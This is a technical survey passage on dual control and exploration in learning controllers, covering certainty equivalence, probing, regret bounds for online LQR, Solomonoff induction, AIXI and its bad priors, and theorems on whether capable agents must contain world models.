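A probe worsens the controller's performance once and improves it at every later step, so a longer horizon justifies a bigger probe. With two steps left, no probe of any size is worthwhile.

Certainty equivalence does worst when the mean estimate is exactly zero. If the initial mean is 1, the certainty-equivalent action is $u=1$, which halves the variance even though it isn't chosen to do so, and the total loss over ten steps is at most 5.5. If the initial mean is 0.1, the first action reduces the variance by only 1 percent, so a controller that starts near zero learns, but very slowly.

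With a mean of 1, a little deliberate probing helps even over two steps. Playing 1.2 instead of 1 lowers the total from 1.50 to 1.45. A small deviation $\delta$ from the certainty-equivalent action directly adds only $\delta^2$ to the total, while the information it provides reduces the total by about $\delta/2$. This is the basic reason small probes are often worthwhile. At a mean of zero, this advantage disappears over two steps because, by symmetry, the information also grows only as the square of the deviation.

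### Can certainty equivalence survive a dual effect?

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published a theorem that became the standard answer to when probing is pointless. As Derpich and Yüksel (2022) restate it in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, the theorem assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost but allows a nonlinear sensor. According to the theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order.

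The "if" half extends the argument from the boat example. The cost-to-go is a quadratic term in the state plus a remainder that depends on how uncertain later estimates will be. Without a dual effect, no action can change that remainder.

The "only if" half is false. Its proof assumes that certainty equivalence is optimal for every penalty on effort. If the remainder depended on the current action, its minimum would then have to be at the certainty-equivalent action. But that action changes with the penalty on current effort and the remainder does not, so the remainder would need its minimum at many different actions at once. Derpich and Yüksel found that this argument fails when the estimate of the state is zero, because the certainty-equivalent action is then zero whatever the penalty.

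Their counterexample is a boat that starts near the line. The crew gets no useful reading at first, then one from the earlier side-of-the-line sensor, which is most informative when the belief is centred on the line. With the dynamics and drift of the earlier boat example, the error variance after the side reading averages 0.73 if the crew does not push and 0.94 if it pushes one metre. Pushing therefore has a dual effect, but not pushing is both the most informative action and the certainty-equivalent one.

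The coincidence would generally disappear if the initial estimate were a few metres off the line, because the best push for steering would then differ from the best push for sensing. Derpich and Yüksel's replacement condition is more useful in practice. Actions need to leave the error variance unchanged only within some set of policies that contains an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. Their example is a sensor that is exact within a certain range and noisy beyond it. A badly chosen push could send the state out of range and make the estimate less accurate, so the control has a dual effect in the 1974 sense. Certainty equivalence remains optimal because no sensible policy makes such a push.

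Wang and colleagues weaken the requirement differently. In their model the variance always depends on the action, so the classical condition fails everywhere. They require only that the expected cost-to-go not depend on the action. When this holds, the certainty-equivalent action is optimal for that step, provided it minimises the immediate cost.

Suppose the cost-to-go is $m^2+\lambda P$, where $m$ is the mean and $P$ is the variance, and an action reduces the variance by $\eta$. The action also makes the next mean uncertain, which raises the expected value of $m^2$ by $\eta$, while the variance term falls by $\lambda\eta$. The expected cost therefore changes by $(1-\lambda)\eta$. The controller should probe if $\lambda>1$ and avoid information if $\lambda<1$. At $\lambda=1$ the two effects cancel, so the controller has no reason to probe, although probing would still reduce its uncertainty.

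For smooth cost-to-go functions, Wang and colleagues prove that the cancellation is complete exactly when

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2J}{\partial m^2},$$

which is the equation for heat spreading along a rod. Its solutions have a simple meaning. They are the functions $J(m,P)$ that equal the average, over the current belief, of what the future would cost if $\theta$ were known. Probing is worthless, in other words, when ignorance adds nothing to future costs.

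That reading also implies that the condition will rarely hold. In the ten-step example, the future cost would be zero if $\theta$ were known but is positive when $\theta$ is uncertain, so the condition fails at every step before the last. The result also covers only a single step with a given cost-to-go, and does not provide a complete multi-step problem in which the condition holds at every step.

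The case of $\lambda<1$ is also somewhat suspect. A controller that will act optimally later can always ignore what it has learned, so free information cannot raise its expected cost. An incentive to avoid information can come only from a mistaken estimate of future costs. Planners that use approximate cost-to-go functions could well make this mistake.

### Caution, and controllers that stop acting

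Uncertainty about the effect of an action is often a reason to do less. If the strength $b$ of an engine has variance $\sigma^2$, a push $u$ adds $u^2\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. Bar-Shalom and Tse call the resulting restraint *caution* and compared it with probing in a series of two-period problems:

$$x_{k+1}=ax_k+bu_k+c+v_k,$$

where the controller sees $x_k$ exactly and does not know $b$. They estimated the cost of each possible first action from 10,000 simulated runs. In one case, certainty equivalence opened with an action of 5.30 and cost 17.18 on average. The best opening was 2.46, with a cost of 12.50.

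The best first action was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one in five of the seven cases and larger in the other two. One of those two did not penalize the position after the first period, so experimenting early carried little penalty. The best first action there was 0.85, compared with 0.34 under certainty equivalence.

In the other case, the initial estimate of $b$ was zero. The problem is like steering a boat that a current carries 3.5 metres further in each period, with an engine that is equally likely to push it either way. The certainty-equivalent rule and three more elaborate adaptive rules all start with the engine off, and each has a total expected loss of 24.10. The best first move is a push of 1.67, which reduces the total to 17.60. It raises the expected loss in the first period from about 6.2 to 7.2 but lowers it in the second from about 17.9 to 10.4.

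Here a probe is well worth making even with only one later period in which to use the information, while in the $\theta$ example with a mean of zero it never is. A long horizon can therefore make information valuable, but so can a single later decision with enough at stake.

Caution can also prevent learning altogether. Klenske and Hennig give the rule that minimises expected cost one step ahead, when the estimate of $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and $U$ is the penalty on effort:

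$$u=-\frac{a\mu x}{U+\sigma^2+\mu^2}.$$

Suppose the boat is 10 metres from the line, $a$, $\mu$, $U$ and the noise variance are all 1, and $\sigma^2$ is 998. The cautious push is 0.01 metres. It leaves the variance of $b$ at 907, so the next push will be almost as small. Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. A certainty-equivalent crew would push with a strength of 5 and learn $b$ almost exactly, but its expected squared error would be about 25,000. Neither crew chooses a push large enough to be informative and small enough to be safe, because neither rule accounts for what the crew will learn.

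### Sensors that work better in some places

An action can have a dual effect even if the controller has a perfect model of its system. Sensors often work better in some places than in others, so moving changes how accurately the controller can observe the system. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) changes only the sensor noise in the standard linear-Gaussian model. The noise variance is $R(x)=1+x^2$, so readings are most precise near $x=0$.

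The agent's belief about its next position has variance 2 whichever action it takes. In a Gaussian model, a reading provides $\tfrac12\ln\frac{2+R}{R}$ nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

- If the agent stays at 0, the noise variance is 1. The reading carries about 0.55 nats and leaves an error variance of 0.67.
- If the agent moves to 2, the noise variance is 5. The reading carries about 0.17 nats and leaves an error variance of 1.43.

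Both figures are approximate because Corva's agent evaluates the noise at its best guess of where it will be. Corva also discusses averaging the noise over the whole belief, which gives about 0.26 and 0.13 nats, so staying is still better, but by a factor of two instead of three. Under either rule, the agent's belief is a Gaussian approximation of the true one, and Corva leaves open whether the exact error variance has a dual effect in the classical sense.

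The result matters for *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions by a single measure that rewards both preferred observations and expected information. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that in linear-Gaussian models with additive control, the information term is the same for every action. Curiosity therefore has no influence on behaviour in these models, although the theory's supporters often present it as automatic. Corva builds on this proof and recognises that these models lack a dual effect, a property that control theorists had studied for fifty years. If the noise depends on position, both the dual effect and curiosity return.

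However, more information is not always more useful. Another of Corva's examples has two hidden numbers, each with a variance of 1 and its own sensor. By moving, the agent can change the sensors' noise variances from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1. The total information is 0.55 nats in both places, so an agent that values information only by quantity is indifferent between them. An agent whose objective depends only on the first number should stay where the first sensor is better. An information bonus is easy to add to a forecaster because it can be computed without an objective, but the value of a probe depends on the objective.

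### Models that their own actions never test

If the crew in the boat example can see the boat's position exactly, its best rule under the model it has used so far is still a push of $-0.618x$, with an expected loss of 1.618 per minute. Each push should leave 0.382 of any displacement a minute later.

Now suppose the engine is disconnected, and a current happens to carry the boat back towards the line, so that 0.382 of any displacement remains after a minute. The crew's pushes do nothing, but the boat moves exactly as the crew expected, and the crew's loss is the 1.618 it expected. If it stopped pushing, its loss would be 1.171. As long as the crew keeps to its rule, it can't discover the mistake from any amount of data, because every observation fits the wrong model as well as the right one.

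The crew's model perfectly forecasts the crew's own voyage, but as a world model it is wrong about every push except the one the crew makes. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) defines a model's prediction error relative to the policy that collected the data. By that definition, the crew's model has the smallest possible error under the crew's policy and a large error under most others.

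Economists and control theorists call this *incomplete learning*, and it can happen without such a contrived accident. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) studies decision makers whose set of possible models includes the true one and whose actions respond smoothly to their beliefs. Under mild conditions, for almost every true model, with probability one they fail to learn it, and their actions settle where the results match what they expect.

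The proof works by contradiction. To learn the model completely, a decision maker has to keep varying its actions, and the total variation must grow without limit. But if it did learn the model, its beliefs would converge, and so would the actions that depend on them, quickly enough to keep the total variation finite. The decision maker experiments less as it gets closer to the truth, so it doesn't learn the model completely.

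A wrong model can be good enough for the current task. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes how the designers of adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves during operation, came to put stability first, parameter estimation second and optimisation last. The crew with the dead engine keeps its boat near the line, and its error costs 0.447 a minute. The error becomes serious when the task changes. If someone asks the crew to hold the boat ten metres to the right, its plan will fail at once. The crew will then have a chance to learn, because the new task requires pushes that test the model.

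### Why a little random noise is often enough

The simplest remedy is to add random variation to the actions. *Regret Analysis of Certainty Equivalence Policies in Continuous-Time Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2022) argues that a good adaptive controller must randomise, and so must deviate from the feedback law that would be optimal if it knew the system. If the crew with the dead engine occasionally pushed at random, they would soon notice that pushing made no difference.

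Theorists measure the loss from such experiments by *regret*, the total loss over $T$ steps minus the loss of the best linear controller for the true system. In the $\theta$ example, always playing zero has a regret of $T$, since the loss per step never shrinks. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average excess loss per step goes to zero.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) works out the trade-off for a linear system with quadratic costs and unknown dynamics. The controller applies certainty equivalence to its estimate of the dynamics and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each action. The noise itself costs an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$ per step. It also reduces the squared error of the model to about $1/(T\sigma^2)$. The loss from a wrong model is proportional to its squared error, so small errors do very little harm. Over $T$ steps,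 and leaving out constants,

$$\text{regret}\approx\frac1{\sigma^2}+T\sigma^2.$$

Over 10,000 steps, a noise variance of 1 gives a regret of about 10,000, nearly all of it from the noise, and a variance of 0.0001 gives about the same regret, nearly all of it from the poor model. The best choice is $\sigma^2=1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.01 here and gives a regret of 200. With this choice, regret grows as $\sqrt T$. The bound for the single best probe in the $\theta$ example also grows as $\sqrt T$ and is also about 200 over 10,000 steps.

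Could a controller that planned its experiments carefully do much better? Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that it could not. They assume that the controller observes the full state. For a system with $d_x$ state variables and $d_u$ controls, the best achievable regret grows as

$$\sqrt{d_u^2\,d_x\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and certainty equivalence plus random noise achieves it. Other researchers had conjectured that regret could grow only as a power of $\log T$. The proof that it can't uses a family of systems like the boat with the dead engine. If the controller plays the law that is optimal for one of them, all of them produce identical data. Doing well on the whole family therefore requires departing from that law by enough to tell its members apart, and this costs at least on the order of $\sqrt T$.

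Regret can be lower still if the controller starts with partial knowledge. Suppose the crew knows its engine's strength but not how the boat drifts. It can subtract the effect of each push and learn the drift from ordinary operation, because random disturbances keep moving the boat. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) analyzes the case where only a few parameters are unknown and normal operation already reveals them. The controller then needs no added noise, and its regret is much smaller than $\sqrt T$ over a substantial range of $T$.

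This is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn a forecaster into a controller. In linear-quadratic problems, learning a model and using it remain almost entirely separate, and the only addition is a little noise that requires no planning. But the growth rate omits constants that can be enormous. Simchowitz and Foster's bound on the loss from a wrong model is $142\,\lVert P\rVert^8$ times the model's squared error, where $P$ is now the cost-to-go matrix, not a variance.

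For the boat, that cost-to-go coefficient is 1.618. If the boat's displacement instead grew by 10 percent a minute and its engine had a hundredth of the strength, the coefficient would rise to about 2,100 and the bound would rise by a factor of roughly $10^{25}$. The actual loss could be far below the bound, but the system would still be hard to learn. Just to be confident which way the engine pushes, the crew would have to estimate its strength to within about 0.005. With noise of variance 1, this would take a total squared effort of about 40,000, while the boat drifted away. Some linear systems are therefore very hard to learn, although the same $\sqrt T$ applies to them.

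### When probing has to be planned

Random noise works in linear-quadratic problems because any variation in the pushes reveals something about the engine, wherever the boat is. In general reinforcement learning problems, useful information may lie at the end of a long, specific sequence of actions. Simchowitz and Foster note that exploring by random deviations can then take time that grows exponentially with the horizon.

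An agent is in a corridor of thirty doors, each with two handles. A wrong handle sends it back to the start, and the only reward is behind the last door. If the agent picks handles at random, it gets through about once in a billion attempts. If it instead returns each time to the furthest door it has reached and tries a handle it hasn't tested there, it fails at most thirty times. Certainty equivalence doesn't help here, because an agent that has never seen a reward has no reason to prefer the handles that worked.

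A position-dependent sensor like Corva's can raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If readings are good only in a distant region, small random movements around the current position will not reach it. The agent has to spend effort travelling there on purpose before it learns anything.

Probing also needs planning when mistakes are permanent. A chemical plant can't be restarted after each attempt the way a computer game can. Klenske and Hennig describe such ongoing tasks as the hardest for simple exploration methods, because the controller may not return to a familiar state. The size and timing of each probe then matter as much as its direction.

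Planning a probe optimally is difficult because it requires solving the cost-to-go equation for belief states, with the unknown parameters now included in the belief. Klenske and Hennig show that even with one unknown gain and two steps, the expected cost has no closed form. Sampling can still solve that case, but they knew of no one who had used it successfully for longer horizons in continuous problems.

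Practical methods therefore rely on approximation. Bar-Shalom and Tse's algorithm makes a provisional plan, then estimates how much each remaining uncertainty would add to the plan's cost. By 1976 it could handle a 20-period problem with three state variables and six unknown parameters in about 45 seconds on a mainframe, but its results were unreliable. For the engine with an unknown direction, it chose a push of 2.40 and achieved most of the possible reduction in cost. In several other cases it did worse than a simple cautious rule, and in one it did slightly worse than certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that none of the algorithms they tested was consistently superior.

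Learning and control can still be partly separated when actions affect what can be known. Malikopoulos (2022), in *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, proves that future belief states depend on the actions a controller has taken, not on the strategy that selected them. An engineer can therefore compute a strategy in advance for every possible belief and leave estimating the actual belief until the system is running. Malikopoulos illustrates this with automated cars that cross an intersection without traffic lights. The precomputed strategy is optimal for the real system once learning has revealed the belief state. But this guarantee depends on the learning succeeding, and in the ten-step example a controller that always plays zero never learns anything.

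Certainty equivalence with added noise therefore requires only one best-fitting world model from the forecaster, but planned probing requires a full belief about which models are still possible. Training a forecaster to predict accurately does not necessarily produce such a belief in a form a planner can use.

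## Does a perfect predictor yield an agent, and does an agent contain a predictor?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method for predicting any sequence of bits with unlimited computing time. Its belief covers every computable model of the world, so in theory it has the full belief that planned probing requires. Marcus Hutter later built an ideal agent, AIXI, around the same predictor, so the difference between the two is what an agent needs beyond prediction. Recent theorems address the converse, whether a capable agent must contain a predictor.

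### Solomonoff's predictor

Imagine running a general-purpose computer on random bits, so that a program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Solomonoff's predictor gives each sequence $x$ the probability that the computer's output starts with $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

To forecast the next bit, Solomonoff induction drops every program that contradicts the data so far. It then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that continue with 1 against those that continue with 0. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so if a 100-bit program and a 120-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one has about a million times the weight.

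Suppose a computable process generates the data, and the shortest program for its probabilities has $K$ bits. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and $\xi_t$ the predictor's probability. Solomonoff's main result, which Hutter restates in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K,$$

up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer. If $K$ is 100, the squared errors add up to about 35 over an infinite sequence. On average, fewer than 3,500 of the forecasts are ever off by more than 0.1.

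If the sequence has no randomness, the predictor gets at most about $K$ bits wrong. Its total log loss is at most $K$ bits, and each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss, because the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of ½ or less.

Accurate forecasts are also enough for good decisions as long as the decisions don't affect the data. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares two decision makers who each take the action with the lowest expected loss, one using Solomonoff's forecasts and the other the true probabilities. If the informed one loses $L$ in total, with at most 1 at stake each time, the other loses at most

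$$2K\ln2+2\sqrt{L\,K\ln2}$$

more. For $K=100$ and $L=10{,}000$, this is about 1,800. The bettor on the bill is in this position, so for such bets a near-perfect predictor needs only one line of arithmetic to become a near-perfect agent.

### What AIXI adds

AIXI weights programs in the same way, but each program $q$ now takes the agent's actions as input. At each step it returns a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$:

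$$\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

At step $k$, AIXI chooses the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{k:m}\mid\text{history},a_{k:m}).$$

Each sum averages over what the agent might observe, and each maximum picks the best action given everything observed by then. Programmers call this alternation *expectimax*. It is the belief-state recursion for a partially observed problem, with rewards in place of costs and the program that generates the world as the hidden state. AIXI therefore accounts for what it will learn from each action and probes whenever its beliefs imply that probing is worthwhile.

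Hutter had to add an action channel, a reward channel, a horizon $m$ and an unlimited search to turn Solomonoff's forecaster into this agent. The programs take actions as inputs, not as data to predict, which makes the forecaster a world model. The horizon matters because the reward for a good action often comes late. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, even if the reward were based on piece count.

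A computer can approach Solomonoff's forecasts only in the limit, and AIXI is not computable either, but limited versions work on small problems. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Why the predictor's guarantee does not carry over

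AIXI's predictions also converge to the truth, but only along the history its own actions produce. To choose well, it needs accurate predictions for actions it did not take, and the bound doesn't cover those. The crew with the disconnected engine made the same kind of mistake, which control theorists call incomplete learning.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives two examples in which no agent can match the forecaster's guarantee. In the first, an agent must pick one of two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the other to no reward at all. A forecaster watching someone else choose would predict wrongly at most once. The agent can choose only once, and whichever door it picks, there is a possible world in which that door gives it nothing.

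The second example is like a safe with about a million ($2^{20}$) possible codes, where the right code has no description shorter than its own 20 bits. A forecaster that watches the owner type the code every day gets only about 20 bits wrong in total. An agent that has to open the safe itself and finds out only whether each attempt worked may need about a million attempts. The bound on mistakes is roughly $K$ for a forecaster and $2^K$ for an agent.

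### Priors that leave an agent stuck

No agent can avoid those losses, but AIXI can also suffer losses that other agents would avoid. The weights on programs are AIXI's *prior*, its belief before seeing any data, and they depend on which computer defines program length. This choice has little effect on a forecaster, because switching computers adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can have an enormous effect on an agent.

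Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy, such as a lazy one that is expected to earn 0.3 per step when rewards can be as high as 1. Now define a "hell" world $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the lazy policy, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The new prior combines them:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

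With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent initially assigns 91 percent probability to deviation leading to hell. It can expect at most about 0.09 per step from deviating, even if the ordinary mixture predicted the maximum reward, so it keeps earning 0.3. Its belief in hell never changes, because both components predict the same observations while the agent obeys.

This agent's forecasts of its own history exactly match those of an agent with the ordinary prior at every step, so no test of its forecasting accuracy could reveal the problem. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random, even though AIXI contains a version of Solomonoff's predictor.

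Their *indifference prior* makes every policy look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a third bad prior, which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded computing time, from taking any actions.

These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter agree that the computers behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The constructions prove that good forecasting doesn't guarantee good action, but they don't show that typical priors lead to bad behaviour. A Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally in one large class of environments, those that are fully observed and ergodic, which means roughly that no mistake is permanent.

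Added exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. The agent in the example would draw a world other than hell about 9 percent of the time, and could then discover that deviating is safe.

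Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment and for every universal prior. This guarantee is limited because it compares the agent's reward only with the best it could still get from its current position. An agent that chose the wrong door and can never leave therefore counts as optimal. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. When mistakes are permanent, an agent can correct a bad prior through exploration only by taking risks that the prior implies it should avoid, and the prior may be right about some of them.

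### The cost of search

An agent with a good prior and an accurate model still has to find a policy. This is easy for small problems with no hidden state. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it needs about a billion operations, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so a hundred on-off switches have about $10^{30}$ possible settings.

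Hidden states make the problem even harder. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a finite horizon in a partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial amount of memory is therefore enough to solve it, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

A planner can avoid listing the states by sampling possible futures from a simulator. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described such a method in 1999. It samples $C$ outcomes for each of $A$ actions, and repeats this from every outcome until it has looked $H$ steps ahead. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows as $(AC)^H$. With 10 actions and 10 samples of each, the planner has to examine $10^{10}$ futures to look 5 steps ahead and $10^{20}$ to look 10 steps ahead. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that for any planner with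 access only to such a simulator, there are problems where the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

AIXI's search grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. It treats the complete history as the state, so no state recurs and it can't reuse earlier calculations as dynamic programming does. With two actions and two possible percepts, searching 30 steps ahead involves about $10^{18}$ branches. Practical planners therefore look only a short way ahead and use learned estimates for the rest.

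### From competence to a model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator acts deterministically. A regulator that takes the same action in every state would qualify as a "model", so the theorem does not prove that agents need world models, though people have often cited it as proof.

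An agent with a single goal often doesn't need to contain a model. The boat's regulator is one number, 0.618, and many combinations of engine strength, drift and costs give the same number. Richens and colleagues therefore consider agents that can achieve many different goals. They prove their theorem under the following assumptions.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other.
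- The agent observes the full state and acts deterministically, given the history and a goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number $n$ is the *depth* of the goal.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

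Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Someone who can see only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives a procedure for querying the agent. Suppose a robot can press a button with a loose contact, so that a lamp lights on 30 percent of presses. Someone who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then press the button ten times with the lamp lighting at most $r$ times, or raise its right arm and then press ten times with the lamp lighting more than $r$ times. The robot has to raise an arm before the first press, and its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

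For $r=2$, the chance of at most two successes is 38 percent, so a robot that always chooses optimally raises its right arm. For $r=3$, the chance of at most three successes is 65 percent, so it raises its left. Without seeing anyone press the button, the questioner learns from the switch at $r=3$ that the median number of successes in ten presses is three, and hence that the lamp lights on roughly 30 percent of presses.

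A less reliable robot gives a less precise answer. If it is only guaranteed to reach half of the best possible success rate ($\delta=0.5$), it might choose wrongly at $r=2$ or $r=3$, where the alternatives are fairly close, but not at $r=1$ or $r=4$, where the worse alternative has less than a fifth of the better one's chance of success. The switch must therefore happen somewhere from 2 to 4.

For a transition probability of 0.5, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is

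$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{100\times0.9}}\approx0.075,$$

so the estimate is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action and one for the outcome, so depth 101 allows 50 attempts after the opening move. The standard error of a frequency measured over 50 real trials would be 0.071. The robot's choices are therefore guaranteed to be nearly as informative about this transition as watching it 50 times.

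| Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | True probability $P$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1 percent, the model's estimate can be off by 1.5 percentage points, so the model may give it a probability of zero. If that outcome is a serious accident, someone extracting the model would most want to know that it can happen.

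Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only one-step goals need not reveal any model. Suppose the robot wants the lamp to light immediately and can press one of two buttons. Its choice shows at most which button is more likely to work. It would make the same choice if the buttons worked 90 and 80 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent, so the choice puts no limit on either probability by itself. Longer goals reveal more because the agent has to weigh how often something will happen, which depends on the size of the probability.

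### How demanding the assumptions are

A real agent will fail completely at some goals, which sets $\delta$ to 1 and makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent failed completely at some goals at every depth they tried. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as the theorem would suggest. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

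The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof uses only a small fraction of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further, to goals with two alternatives. If a lamp lights on 10 percent of presses, one success (10 percent) is less likely than 21 failures in a row (10.9 percent) but more likely than 22 (9.8 percent), so an optimal agent's preference changes between 21 and 22 failures. This change alone places the probability of the lamp lighting between about 0.099 and 0.103.

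Cifuentes also allows the agent to act randomly, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is necessary for this kind of questioning because an agent that picks between the two alternatives by coin flip, and carries out its choice well, achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the probabilities. For $P=0.5$, depth 101 and $\delta=0.1$, allowing random actions raises the largest possible error from 0.075 to about 0.12.

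Few developers would train a robot on even the simplified goals, such as lighting a lamp at most three times in ten, and an agent that can achieve only the goals people normally give it may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent uses the information. It can be possible to work out the transition probabilities from a policy even if the agent doesn't store them in any recognisable form or plan with them.

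### Hidden states and average performance

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that don't observe the full state, and the result holds even if the agent receives the same observation in every state. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Only the opening move requires knowledge. After that, moving at random is optimal for the goals in the proof, because there is no deadline and the agent eventually reaches the right state. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent may not need to know the underlying world at all.

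*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets instead. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "open the left drawer and find the key". Before the actions are carried out, the agent bets on whether the result will occur. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. Nayebi requires only that regret be low on average over many tests, so the paper's result is still useful if the agent fails a few of them completely.

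If the result has probability $\tfrac12+m$ or $\tfrac12-m$, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, its regret is

$$w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If a result has a probability of 75 or 25 percent, an agent with an average regret of 5 percent bets wrongly at most 7.5 percent of the time. An agent therefore can't have low regret unless it can tell which results are likely. Nayebi uses the same idea to recover transition probabilities in fully observed environments. With 1,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 1 percent, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.07.

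Nayebi proves that the agent also needs memory in partially observed environments. Suppose an agent saw someone put a key in the left drawer on some days and in the right drawer on others, and both drawers are now closed. Opening the left drawer will reveal the key with probability 0.9 on the first kind of day and 0.1 on the second. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two kinds of day, it wins half its bets on the outcome on average when it could have won 90 percent. Its regret is 44 percent, the share of possible wins it missed. Any agent with lower regret must remember something about where the key went.

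Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi shows that the best bet on every test can be the same in two environments with different probabilities. The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between each test and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds. With ten different lotteries per test and an average regret of 1 percent, the root-mean-square error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

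These results cover hidden states, but they require the agent to do something close to forecasting. The actions in each test are fixed in advance, and the bet has no effect on the environment. An agent that does well has shown that it can predict the consequences of given actions, so it is not very surprising that it must contain something like a predictive model. The theorems don't settle the harder question of whether an agent that only has to control a partially observed system well must contain one.

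### A model does not come with a policy

In a small, fully observed environment, extracting a predictor from an agent or building an agent from a predictor takes little computation. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and asking the agent 51 questions about each, enough for goals with 50 attempts, makes about 100,000 questions in total. Dynamic programming can then use the resulting model to compute a policy for an ordinary reward in a fraction of a second.

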